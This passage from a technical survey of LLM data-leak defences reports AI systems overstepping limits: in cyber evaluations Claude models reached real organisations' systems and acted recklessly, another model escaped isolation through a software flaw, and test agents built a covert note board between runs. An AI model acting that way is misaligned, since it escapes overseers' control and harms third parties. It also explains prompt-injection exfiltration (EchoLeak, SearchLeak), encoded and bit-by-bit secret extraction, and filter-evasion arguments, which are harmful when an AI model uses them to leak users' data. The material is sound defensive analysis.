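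Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) describe the earlier experiment, a competition, in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*. Teams protected a random six-character secret with a system prompt and, if they wished, a filter written in code and another run by a language model. Other teams attacked these defences in 137,063 chats and broke each of the 44 at least once. All three winning defences had code that looked for the secret and common variations of it.

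The results differ mainly because the two experiments counted leaks differently. In the competition, attackers had to submit the correct secret, whatever form it had taken in the reply. They had ten guesses per defence, so their chance of guessing it by luck was less than 1 in 5 billion. Deep and colleagues instead had a program search each reply for the secrets, the chatbot's name and long phrases from the system prompt. The filter searched for the same kind of text, so if a reply had contained the token in an encoded form, the filter would have let it through and the scoring program would have recorded no leak.

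The zero therefore shows that the filter worked as intended, but the attacker may still have learned something. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss reworded and encoded secrets. A filter for exact strings also can't stop attacks that extract information from changes in the model's refusals, because the secret never appears in a reply. Deep and colleagues report that some attacks on the other defences worked this way.

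The competition was also harder on the defences because attackers could send several messages, whereas Deep and colleagues tested only single messages. About 32% of successful chats contained more than one message from the attacker, compared with about 18% of unsuccessful ones. However, the competition used GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which are much easier to trick than current models. Some attackers used the filters to check their guesses, since a reply could change when it contained the real secret.

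Deep and several co-authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company's product. The paper's attack count is also inconsistent, because it describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. The scoring is a more serious problem than either of these, because it would have missed the same leaks in any number of attacks.

Another result suggests that the filter added little to a combination of the other defences. Without the filter, the combination leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the leaks contained only the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions, never a whole secret. The worst leak scored 0.10, while each complete secret was worth 0.30.

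Even a test with perfect scoring can miss leaks if it tries too few prompts. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, planted secrets in models and recorded the response to each of 4,096 prompts. In cases where at least one prompt produced a leak, a random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak about 41% of the time.

### Secrets in replies that never state them

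A model's reply can leak a secret even when no reader would find it there. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a random number. All eight refused every direct request for it. The researchers also gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing other numbers of the same length, and collected replies with 1,000 different secrets for each model and length. They then trained small language models to guess the secret from the replies, and tested them on secrets not used in training.

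These were the best results, as the share of secrets guessed completely:

| Length of secret | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 digits | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| 4 digits | 82% | 44% | 0.01% |

With eight digits, the best method guessed 41% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's individual digits correctly, against 10% by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked much less, and according to the paper, neither exceeded chance with four or more digits. However, the paper also reports that seven of the eight models, which must include Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked the first of eight digits more than 30% of the time.

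The leak probably happens because models avoid the number they are protecting. Across the eight models, those that avoided it more also leaked more, although this mostly reflects the gap between the leaky models and the resistant ones. Guesses about Claude Opus 4.6's number were no better than chance when the instruction was terse, but got 64% of digits right when it was a long and emphatic policy. A developer who responds to leaks by writing a sterner instruction may therefore make this kind of leak worse.

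An exact-string filter consistently leaves out the secret whatever the model does, much as deleting the PIN from every reply did. Suppose a model writes lists of ten different random two-digit numbers, and the filter blocks every list that contains the secret one. Any other number is missing from a given list about 90% of the time. After 66 unblocked lists, there is a better than 90% chance that the secret is the only number that hasn't appeared. Reaching the same probability for a four-digit PIN would take about 11,500 lists of ten PINs.

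Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) show in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* that an observer who has the model's weights needs far fewer outputs to identify a secret. They put a PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and asked for lists of random even numbers. They discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit. For each candidate PIN, the observer computed how likely the model would be to write the remaining lists if that PIN were in its prompt. About 20 lists were enough to identify 24 of 50 PINs exactly. In a smaller test on two other models, the method identified one of six PINs on one model and none of six on the other.

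A secret word can also leave traces in a text that never mentions it. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a word to keep secret and asked for a story. The word never appeared, but a model keeping "violin" secret described a slender stringed instrument with a bow. A second model, asked which of two stories went with a given word, was right up to 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. Telling Claude Opus 4.6 to avoid anything associated with the word lowered the share of right answers from 78% to 25%. Those answers are nearly as informative, because a reader who knows about the effect can reverse them and be right 75% of the time. Short jokes leaked nothing, since models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret was.

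How much this matters for Priya's figures depends on what Marco can ask for. The attack by Fairoze and colleagues requires the attacker to know the length of the secret and to practise on the same model, and it works best when he can request lists of numbers. Open-ended tasks revealed almost nothing about the digits. In a separate test on one user's profile, the researchers tried to detect whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a particular personal memory in its context while it did routine writing tasks. At the same rate of false alarms, their detector found 14% of the memories that were present, while a model that looked only for explicit mentions found 8%.

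An attacker who can inject instructions does much better, because they can tell the model how to hide the secret. Fairoze and colleagues had an agent encode a nine-digit US Social Security number in a harmless-looking feature of its text, and recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini never wrote the number out openly, but Claude also did so in 69 of its trials, so an exact-string filter covering that text would have stopped nearly all of Claude's trials.

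Small leaks add up over many replies. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) tested several kinds of attack on seven models and reported that the number of queries an attacker needed was inversely proportional to the information each reply leaked. A four-digit PIN contains about 13.3 bits, so an attacker who learns a tenth of a bit per reply would need at least 133 replies to be sure of it.

### Limits on filtering by meaning

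A company could replace the exact-string filter with a model that judges whether a reply gives the secret away. Such a judge makes mistakes, and two papers argue that no filter could be perfect.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) first argues that no filter can correctly tell harmful programs from harmless ones in every case. By Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. The paper acknowledges that the theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real ones.

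Their second argument covers replies of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any encoding the user asks for, that the user can reverse it, and that the filter doesn't know which encoding they are using. It also assumes that an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden. The proof is then short:

1. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others.
2. Some encoding turns a forbidden text y into a permitted text x.
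3. If the user knows that encoding, x tells him what y says, so the filter should have forbidden x.
4. The filter must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

Step 3 is so strict that it forbids "See you at lunch", because two people could have agreed that these words stand for a sales report. To use that code, they would have to know the report in advance or have a short list of possible reports. The argument also applies only to filters that see just the reply. A filter that also sees the user's request might notice a request for an encoding, and Glukhov and colleagues agree that this proof would not cover such a filter.

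The same paper makes a simpler argument that is harder to counter. If a filter permits two different replies, the user can let one stand for 0 and the other for 1, and ask for the secret one bit at a time. This works against any filter that judges each reply separately, as long as the model cooperates. A cap on the number of replies limits how much leaks, as it does with short answers from a quarantined model. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) sets a bound on the expected leakage over a given number of answers and proposes randomising the replies to stay within it.

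Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach their result through cryptography. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve, even with many processors. One such puzzle is to compute

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to square a number t times in a row.

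A language model uses random numbers to choose its words. For any model M, Ball and colleagues construct a model M′ that replaces some of these numbers with a puzzle and an encrypted harmful message. Because both look random, no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart, even if it has more computing time than the models. They prove a similar theorem for filters on prompts, but it applies only to filters that are much faster than the model.

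A hard guarantee has to hold for every possible model, so the proof can use M′ even though nobody would build such an artificial model by accident. The definition of harm is more open to objection, because it is also constructed for the proof and counts a text as harmful because of its hidden message. No practical reader could recover that message either, since solving the puzzle would take too long. The paper treats harm as something determined by the outside world, such as the eventual effects of a complicated business plan. The theorem therefore shows that a perfect filter is impossible for some kinds of harm, but not for every rule a company might want to enforce. As Ball and colleagues note, a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

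### Restricting what the program will do

Rules about actions can be easy to check. Suppose Alex's assistant may send email only to 40 named colleagues. Before each message is sent, ordinary code compares the recipient's address with the list and blocks the message if the address isn't there. More generally, let A be the set of allowed actions. If the code executes a requested action only when it belongs to A, then every action the program takes belongs to A, whichever model is used and whatever it writes.

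A person can also review the whole rule, because it consists of 40 addresses and one comparison. Nobody could review every possible reply, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens.

The same reasoning applies to payments. If a bank lets an agent pay only the accounts that Alex has already saved, the agent can't send his money to a stranger, even if someone swaps a bill. It also can't pay a genuine bill from a new supplier until Alex adds the account.

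An agent that runs commands needs a list of permitted network connections as well as permitted tool calls. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends limiting which websites an agent can open, which services it can call and which accounts it can message, and finds that few agents have even basic limits such as these. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare company that gives each type of agent its own list. The company's research agents can reach only Anthropic's model service, GitHub and a project tracker, and the network blocks and logs every other connection. The company has to keep the lists up to date because the network addresses behind a permitted domain name can change.

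Software can test these blocks before an agent starts. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on computers where the operating system limited network access, protected most files from changes and withheld administrator rights. The same limits applied to any program an agent started. Before each run, probes checked that every restriction was active, and the run did not begin if any probe failed. Under the strictest limits, the task completion rate of all 12 agents fell by 7 to 18 percentage points. Seven of the 89 tasks had become impossible because they required a forbidden action.

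### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI sells a version of this approach to ordinary users. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting that "deterministically disables" features an attacker could use to send data out. The company released it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page, lists what changes:

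| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images from the web | Off |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Off |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked where they conflict with the mode's protections |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators decide |
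| Memory, uploaded files and sharing a conversation | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

When ChatGPT reads a stored copy of a page, no request reaches the site's owner, so the page's address can't carry a secret out. Turning off web images closes one of the routes that the ReLeak attacks used against Copilot.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop prompt injection. Instructions hidden in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong, and might also lead the user to share the conversation or turn the mode off, which takes two clicks for a single chat. OpenAI says the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen" and names enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features as remaining risks. If OpenAI's code works as described, disabling a feature gives a hard guarantee that data can't leave by that route, but data could still leave by any route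 that remains open.

OpenAI advises administrators of managed workspaces to avoid any app action whose effects an attacker might see. Even in a trusted app, an agent that can edit a page may be able to publish a secret there, while an agent that can only read has no direct way to send data through the app.

### What an allowed channel can carry

A list of allowed destinations doesn't control what an agent sends to them. The healthcare company's research agents can reach GitHub, and in the attack by Invariant Labs an agent published its user's salary there. Network restrictions that allow GitHub would have let the salary through. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives another example from OpenAI's internal tests. The agents were allowed to reach a server that supplied software packages, and they used the server's shared login details to build a message board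 for passing notes between runs.

Likewise, if both Priya and Marco are on the assistant's list of 40 colleagues, the list keeps the sales figures from strangers but not from Marco. A rule based on labels could block the message to him. Without labels, the program can still limit how much information gets out by restricting the message as well as the recipients. Glukhov and colleagues suggest a small set of approved templates, which people can check one by one. But a template such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date]" has blanks, and Bob's attack on Alice's assistant extracted a revenue figure using only a date.

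Suppose instead that the assistant may, once and at a set time, send Marco either one of eight fixed sentences or nothing. Its choice among these nine options can reveal at most about 3.2 bits, which is still enough to tell Marco whether sales went up. To reveal nothing about Priya's email, the program would have to choose without using it, which means leaving the email out of the context.

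## How hard guarantees fail

Leaving Priya's email out of the context keeps her figures from Marco whichever model is used, but only if the code actually leaves it out. Every hard guarantee depends on assumptions about the components around the model. If an assumption is false, the proof is still correct, but it does not apply to the system in use.

The guarantees described so far depend on six assumptions:

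- The check runs, and its code is correct.
- Every route to or from the protected data passes through a check.
- The labels and permissions are right.
- The rule forbids what its author meant it to forbid.
- The program tracks every way in which one piece of data can affect another.
- The observer sees only the outputs that the proof takes into account.

### A rule that missed two folders

Companies that use Microsoft 365 can attach sensitivity labels such as "Confidential" to emails and files. Since 2025, they have been able to set a rule that stops Copilot from using the content of anything with a chosen label. Ordinary code checks the label before the model receives the text, so the rule should hold for any model.

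On January 21, 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using confidential emails it was supposed to exclude. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10. The model was not the cause, since it only summarised the text it received.

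Microsoft stated that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", as quoted in TahawulTech's *Error sees Microsoft Copilot gain access to confidential emails*. Copilot also checks the signed-in user's permissions, and that check kept working. But companies set label rules because permissions alone aren't enough. For example, Alex might ask Copilot to draft a project update for the whole company. If one of his confidential emails enters the context, the draft can include its contents, and he may not notice.

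The Office365ITPros post describes a test run after the fix, using a message labelled Confidential about a made-up Project Bunny. When asked about the project, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Even when the rule works, it hides an email's content but not its existence. Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference would hide both.

The post also points out that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so the fault should have been easy to catch. A test with one labelled email in each folder would have revealed it. The code failed whenever Copilot looked in an affected folder, whereas a rare failure in a model might take thousands of trials to find.

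### Routes without a check

The Copilot rule has other gaps that are part of its design. Microsoft's documentation lists them:

- It covers emails only if they were sent on or after January 1, 2025.
- It covers stored files only in SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business.
- It doesn't cover calendar invitations.
- It doesn't scan files that a user uploads with a prompt.

If Priya put her figures in a calendar invitation, the rule would not stop Copilot from using them, whatever label she chose.

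Each Office app also has to run its own check for the rule. The first version covered only Copilot Chat, and Microsoft had to add code to the other apps to extend it, according to Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025). Anderson's reference monitor was a single small mechanism that handled every request. When several programs each run their own check, a mistake in any of them can let data past the rule.

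A missing check can do more damage when isolation is the main protection. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests its hacking skills by asking it to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The test machines were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration left those set up by Irregular, an outside company, connected. Neither company knew, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems, including a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic now counts four incidents involving seven test runs, including a further case found in August.

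According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a prompt cannot block a connection. This statement may have made matters worse, because the models often mistook real systems for part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic believes that working isolation, which does not depend on how a model reasons, would have prevented all four incidents.

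Anthropic ran these tests without its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. That makes sense if the isolation works, but when it failed, almost the only safeguards left were the models' own judgement and training. Anthropic later found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

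The earliest of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't start looking until July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the January case. Anthropic says checking every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The *Permission Denied* experiment took this precaution with its coding agents.

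In OpenAI's case the isolation was in place, but its models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A guarantee that holds whatever the model outputs has to hold even when the output is an attack on the code that enforces it. Assuming that this code is correct becomes riskier as models get better at finding flaws in software. In a third case, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. This was not a failure of isolation, because the testers had deliberately given it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

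### Wrong labels

A program can apply a rule perfectly and still leak data because someone mislabelled it. Copilot's rule checks for a label, so an unlabelled copy of a confidential email passes. Permissions can be wrong too, as when Priya pastes her figures into a page that all staff may read. Without an assistant, such a page might go unread for years because nobody knows where to look, but Copilot's search can find it as soon as someone asks about sales.

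Office365ITPros recommends also using a Microsoft feature that hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. This is cruder than labelling individual files, but one setting for the finance department's site is easier to get right than labels on thousands of documents.

Trust labels are often wrong when a program assigns them based on where text is stored. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but it reads their mailboxes, and anyone can email them. A program that trusts everything in an internal system would therefore trust a stranger's email.

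Labelling emails by sender is better but can still fail. A reply usually quotes the message it answers, so Alex's Sent Items folder also contains other people's text. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* makes a similar point about the Copilot fault, which presumably exposed incoming messages in the same threads. If the program trusts everything Alex has sent, an attacker can get text marked as trusted just by getting Alex to reply to it.

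Tools can introduce the same kind of error. In FIDES, the label of a tool's result combines the labels of the tool call, its arguments and everything the tool may read:

ℓ(result) = ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(arguments) ⊔ ℓ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the stored items that the developer lists as readable by the tool. Suppose a calendar tool also reads a shared notes file that the developer left off the list. Text from the file then gets the calendar's label, and every later check relies on that label. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trusted, so their guarantee doesn't cover a tool whose supplier has hidden instructions in its description.

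Programs that automatically recognise sensitive fields make labelling errors too, and a mistaken endorsement has the same effect as a wrong label. These errors can be harder to find than a bug, because the code does what its developers intended.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with private material and put some of that material into an image address in its answer. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the data to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

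Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the protections that the attack got past:

| Protection | Type | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looked for injected instructions | Best-effort | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| Code that removed outside links from answers | Fixed rule | It missed some ways of writing a link |
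| List of sites from which the browser could load images | Allowlist | Some listed Microsoft services would contact other sites on request |
| Mention of the emails behind an answer | Best-effort | The email asked its reader not to refer to it |

The browser enforced its allowlist correctly, but the list allowed too much. An allowlist like this is meant to keep data from reaching a stranger's server, but it restricts only the servers that the browser contacts directly. It works only if those servers, and any others they can be made to contact, are all safe.

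This is hard to check for a long list. The list that Ravia printed had 29 different entries, and several of them covered every address under a domain. One covered all customers' SharePoint sites, including any that an attacker had set up. Adding a link-preview feature to any listed service can also enlarge F(A) without changing the list.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft completed its fix in May 2025 and that there is no evidence anyone used the attack against real customers. Reddy and Gujral recommend a "hard separation" between outside and trusted text, and suggest tagging the outside text and instructing the model not to follow commands inside the tags. Like other ways of marking outside text, this is only a best-effort protection.

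The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes a similar attack, called SearchLeak, that succeeded against Copilot's enterprise search in June 2026. This time the image address pointed to Bing, which was on the allowlist and would fetch images from other sites. Bing was already on the list Ravia printed a year earlier. Microsoft has fixed this fault too and knows of no malicious use.

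SearchLeak also got past code that was supposed to make images in an answer harmless. The code ran only after Copilot had finished writing, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. The monitors that Schneider studied work because they stop a program before it takes a forbidden step, which this code ran too late to do.

Labels could have stopped both attacks, depending on how the program applied them. In EchoLeak, the stranger's email would have made the context untrusted, and the trust rule would have blocked the image request if the program counted it as a consequential action. In SearchLeak, the attacker's instructions were in a link that filled in the search box when the victim clicked it. A system that trusts the user's messages by default, as FIDES does, would have treated these instructions as coming from Alex. The reader rule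 could still have blocked the outgoing request, unless the program treated every site on the faulty allowlist as a safe destination.

### A branch not taken

Even with correct labels, a program can lose track of how one value affects another. Suppose a model writes the following program for Alex's assistant, and only the sales figures are secret:

1. Set a and b to true.
2. If sales rose, set a to false.
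3. If a is true, set b to false.
4. If b is true, send Marco the message "See you at lunch."

Marco gets this message only if sales rose. A simple tracker follows the program as it runs and marks a variable as secret if the program changes it because of a secret condition. This is what happens:

| Step | If sales rose | If sales fell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | a becomes false and secret | Skipped, so a stays true and public |
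| 3 | Skipped, so b stays true and public | b becomes false and stays public |
| 4 | The program sends the message | The program sends nothing |

The tracker treats b as public in both cases, although b always shows whether sales rose. After a good quarter, b is true because the program skipped an assignment, and the tracker changes labels only when an assignment runs.

Fenton described this problem in the 1970s, and Denning rewrote his example in conventional code. Garby and colleagues found the same flaw in CaMeL, the agent whose planner writes code. In their example, an attacker injects an instruction to reveal whether a customer's balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that tests the balance and then sends an email directly, but it allows one that passes the answer through a skipped branch.

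One remedy is to examine the branch the program skips and mark everything it could have changed. LLMbda instead stops the program when a secret condition would change something public, so here it stops at step 2 if sales rose. As in the earlier LLMbda example, whether the program finishes still reveals one bit.

Leaking a single bit may not matter much, but repeated leaks can reveal the whole secret. An untracked loop restarts CaMeL's programs after a blocked attempt, so each attempt can test a new fact about the secret, such as whether revenue was above $5 million and then whether it was above $7.5 million. Each result can halve the number of possibilities, so 54 attempts are enough to identify a 16-digit card number. Capping the number of attempts would limit the leak, as it does with short answers from a quarantined model.

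### Explicit secrecy

FIDES doesn't promise to stop leaks through the choice of steps. It guarantees explicit secrecy, the weaker property that Costa and colleagues chose over noninterference. To define it, run the agent on stored data d and record the steps it takes. Together, these steps form a function g, which takes the data before the run and returns the data after it. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every d′ with the same public data as d,

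g(d) and g(d′) have the same public data.

An agent violates explicit secrecy if changing the secret, while keeping the agent's steps the same, changes what it makes public. This happens when one step copies the sales figure into a public file, because different figures produce different files.

The lunch program passes this test. After a good quarter, its steps include sending Marco a fixed sentence. Replaying those steps with bad figures sends the same sentence, so explicit secrecy holds, even though the program would never have taken those steps after a bad quarter. Noninterference rules out this leak because it compares what the program would actually do in each case.

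Costa and colleagues estimate that enforcing noninterference would essentially mean barring an agent from any tool call that could change public data once it has used a tool that could read private data. Explicit secrecy is a common compromise, and they cite web browsers and TaintDroid, a tracking system for Android phones, as examples. Explicit secrecy covers an agent that mails out a private document, but not one that visits a travel site only after a good quarter, even though the site's owner could learn something from the visit.

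### Timing and packet sizes

The definition of confidentiality covers everything the observer sees, which can include when a message arrives. Suppose the assistant's first draft to Marco mentions the figures, so the policy engine blocks it and the assistant writes another. The second draft may be harmless, but Marco receives it a little later than usual. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet length from their proof.

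People other than the recipient can observe these things too. Chat services usually send an answer a few words at a time and encrypt each piece. With the usual methods,

size of encrypted text = size of original text + a constant

so anyone watching the connection can work out how long each piece is without decrypting it. Microsoft (2025) lists the people who could do this, including a government with access to an internet provider and someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

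In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether packet sizes and timing reveal the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to 28 models, along with about 11,700 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic and tested them on 20 versions left out of training. On a scale where 100% means perfect separation, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models.

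McDonald and Bar Or considered a more realistic case, with one conversation about money laundering for every 10,000 about other things. They projected that, for the same number of models, an observer could find 5–20% of the money laundering conversations with no false alarms.

This projection is less certain than it sounds. The precision figures in the paper imply that each test used only about 2,340 unrelated conversations. A classifier that raises no false alarms in 2,340 conversations could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.13%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an observer would get about 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations, and if the classifier caught 20% of the real cases, only about 1.5% of the alarms would be correct. On the other hand, the classifiers improved with more training data, and an observer can watch the same person over many conversations.

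The methods that services use to answer faster can also leak information through timing. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them, so predictable text arrives sooner. Carlini and Nasr's *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) showed that these timing differences can reveal the topic of an encrypted conversation and, in restricted settings, the exact message. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) found that these methods also make packet sizes depend on the input.

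Some services also save work by reusing earlier computations when a new prompt resembles an old one. If users share the stored computations, an attacker can send a guess and learn from a fast response that somebody else recently sent something similar. One user's prompt then affects what another user observes, even if the service never shows anyone another user's text.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences, each on a service where the attack worked well:

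| Defence | Classifier's score before | Classifier's score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% |

By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had introduced protections. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its Azure service too small to matter in practice, but all three defences are best-effort because they only make the pattern harder to recognise.

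A service could get a hard guarantee by sending packets of equal size at equal intervals for the same total time after every question. The traffic would then look the same whatever the answer was, but every user would have to wait as long as the slowest answer takes. Sending each answer in one piece is simpler but still reveals its length and how long the model took to write it.

### Rare failures and total failures

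A best-effort protection tends to fail on a small share of ordinary requests, whereas a check in code may work perfectly for years and then fail on every request that reaches a fault. Suppose a company's employees make 10,000 requests a day that would expose confidential email without protection. A model that fails on 0.1% of them exposes email 10 times a day, or 3,650 times a year. If a check in code stops working for 20 days, about as long as Microsoft took to start rolling out the Copilot fix after the first reports, it exposes email 200,000 times. Over a year, the check would expose email less often than the model only if it stopped working for less than nine hours.

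The Copilot fault affected only two folders, so the real difference was smaller. An attacker changes the comparison even more. Adaptive attacks raised the failure rates of many best-effort protections from near zero to above 90%, so the model's 0.1% would probably rise under attack. An attacker can't exploit a fault in a check without knowing about it, and nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak or SearchLeak before Microsoft fixed them. But an attacker who finds such a fault can use it against every company that runs the same software.

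A fault in code is also easier to repair than a fault in a model. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and its customers didn't have to do anything. After a fix like this, engineers can rerun the attack to confirm that the particular fault is gone. If a model leaks a secret, its developer can train it further, but there is no single line of code to correct, and the developer has to measure the failure rate again to find out whether it has fallen.

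Fixing one fault doesn't remove similar ones. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak attacks all used image addresses to get data out of Copilot, and nearly two years passed between the report of EchoLeak and the last ReLeak fix. Wrong labels and badly chosen rules can last even longer because nothing appears to be broken.

Using both kinds of protection can limit the damage when a check fails. If the model that fails on 0.1% of requests had been behind the broken check, the company would have exposed email about 200 times in those 20 days instead of 200,000. This assumes ordinary requests. An attacker who knew about the broken check would still have to get past the model, but could keep trying until somebody repaired the check.

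## Whether hard guarantees are necessary, and what they cost

A check in code can break, as Copilot's did, and a working check can stop Alex's assistant from doing what he asked. Some security researchers think companies need such checks anyway, because they don't count anything that depends on a model's judgement as security. Others regard a model's mistakes as one more risk for a company to manage.

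### The argument for fixed boundaries

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, consider agents that read untrusted text, have access to private data and can act on the outside world. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers adapt, so any defence that a model has learned will face text designed to get past it.
2. A model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and cannot verify where any part of it came from.
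3. Whether an action is authorised depends on who is asking and what the company allows, which the wording of a request cannot settle.
4. Code outside the model therefore has to decide which actions to execute.

The evidence for premise 1 is good. Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, although newer models resist them much better.

Bhattarai and Vu present premise 2 as a theorem. They claim that if a system separates instructions from data by content alone, an attacker can always write text that the model has a non-zero probability of treating as an instruction. In their proof sketch, they argue that a learned boundary is only a rule of thumb about text, so some text must cross it. This assumes the conclusion, because the sketch doesn't rule out training a model to obey only the first 200 tokens, which the developer always writes. An attacker whose text comes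 later couldn't cross that boundary. A non-zero probability could also be as low as one in a trillion. The premise still has practical support, because nobody can confirm that a large model keeps to such a boundary on every input.

Premise 3 doesn't depend on the theorem. If Marco writes in an email that Alex has approved the release of the sales figures, even a perfectly aligned model can't determine from the email alone whether this is true, but code can look for a record of Alex's approval.

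The conclusion follows if security means a guarantee. Bhattarai and Vu insist that it does, and write that a 5% attack success rate is no comfort when one success can expose a company's credentials. Their argument is good for credentials but weaker for an agent whose worst mistake costs $20.

### Whether three mechanisms are enough

Bhattarai and Vu also claim that three mechanisms, which they call Trinity, are sufficient to prevent unauthorised actions:

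- **Action governance:** the model chooses from a finite list of action types, and a policy engine allows or denies each request.
- **Information-flow control:** code checks labels before data moves.
- **Privilege separation:** one component reads untrusted text and can only propose actions, while another executes the approved ones without receiving the raw text.

They state that if the policy engine works and every action passes through it, no model output can cause an action that the engine denies. This is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the engine denies the right actions, and their examples show how easily a rule can go wrong.

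One example rule requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before reading confidential data if the *most recent* input was untrusted. If the agent reads a hostile PDF and then a trusted calendar, the rule no longer applies, even though the hostile text is still in the context.

Their example labels have a similar problem because they form a single scale, from "untrusted" through "internal" to "confidential". If a program combines a stranger's text with a confidential file and keeps the higher label, the result is "confidential", and nothing records the stranger's influence. The two-part labels described earlier avoid this. Both mistakes are easy to fix, but the theorem would still hold for a system that contained them.

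Privilege separation is also weaker here than in Willison's design, because the component that proposes actions reads the hostile text. An attacker may be able to make that component propose any action, and the engine will execute whatever the rules permit. Bhattarai and Vu accept this limit. They claim only to prevent unauthorised actions, and note that someone allowed to send email can still send a harmful message.

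The Trinity paper reports no experiments. It aims to block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and reduce task success by less than 10%, which would be far better than FIDES managed with GPT-4o. Trinity also excludes free-form execution, so a coding agent could not run scripts it had just written. Operating-system limits like those in *Permission Denied* would suit such an agent better than a list of approved actions.

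### Harm from permitted actions

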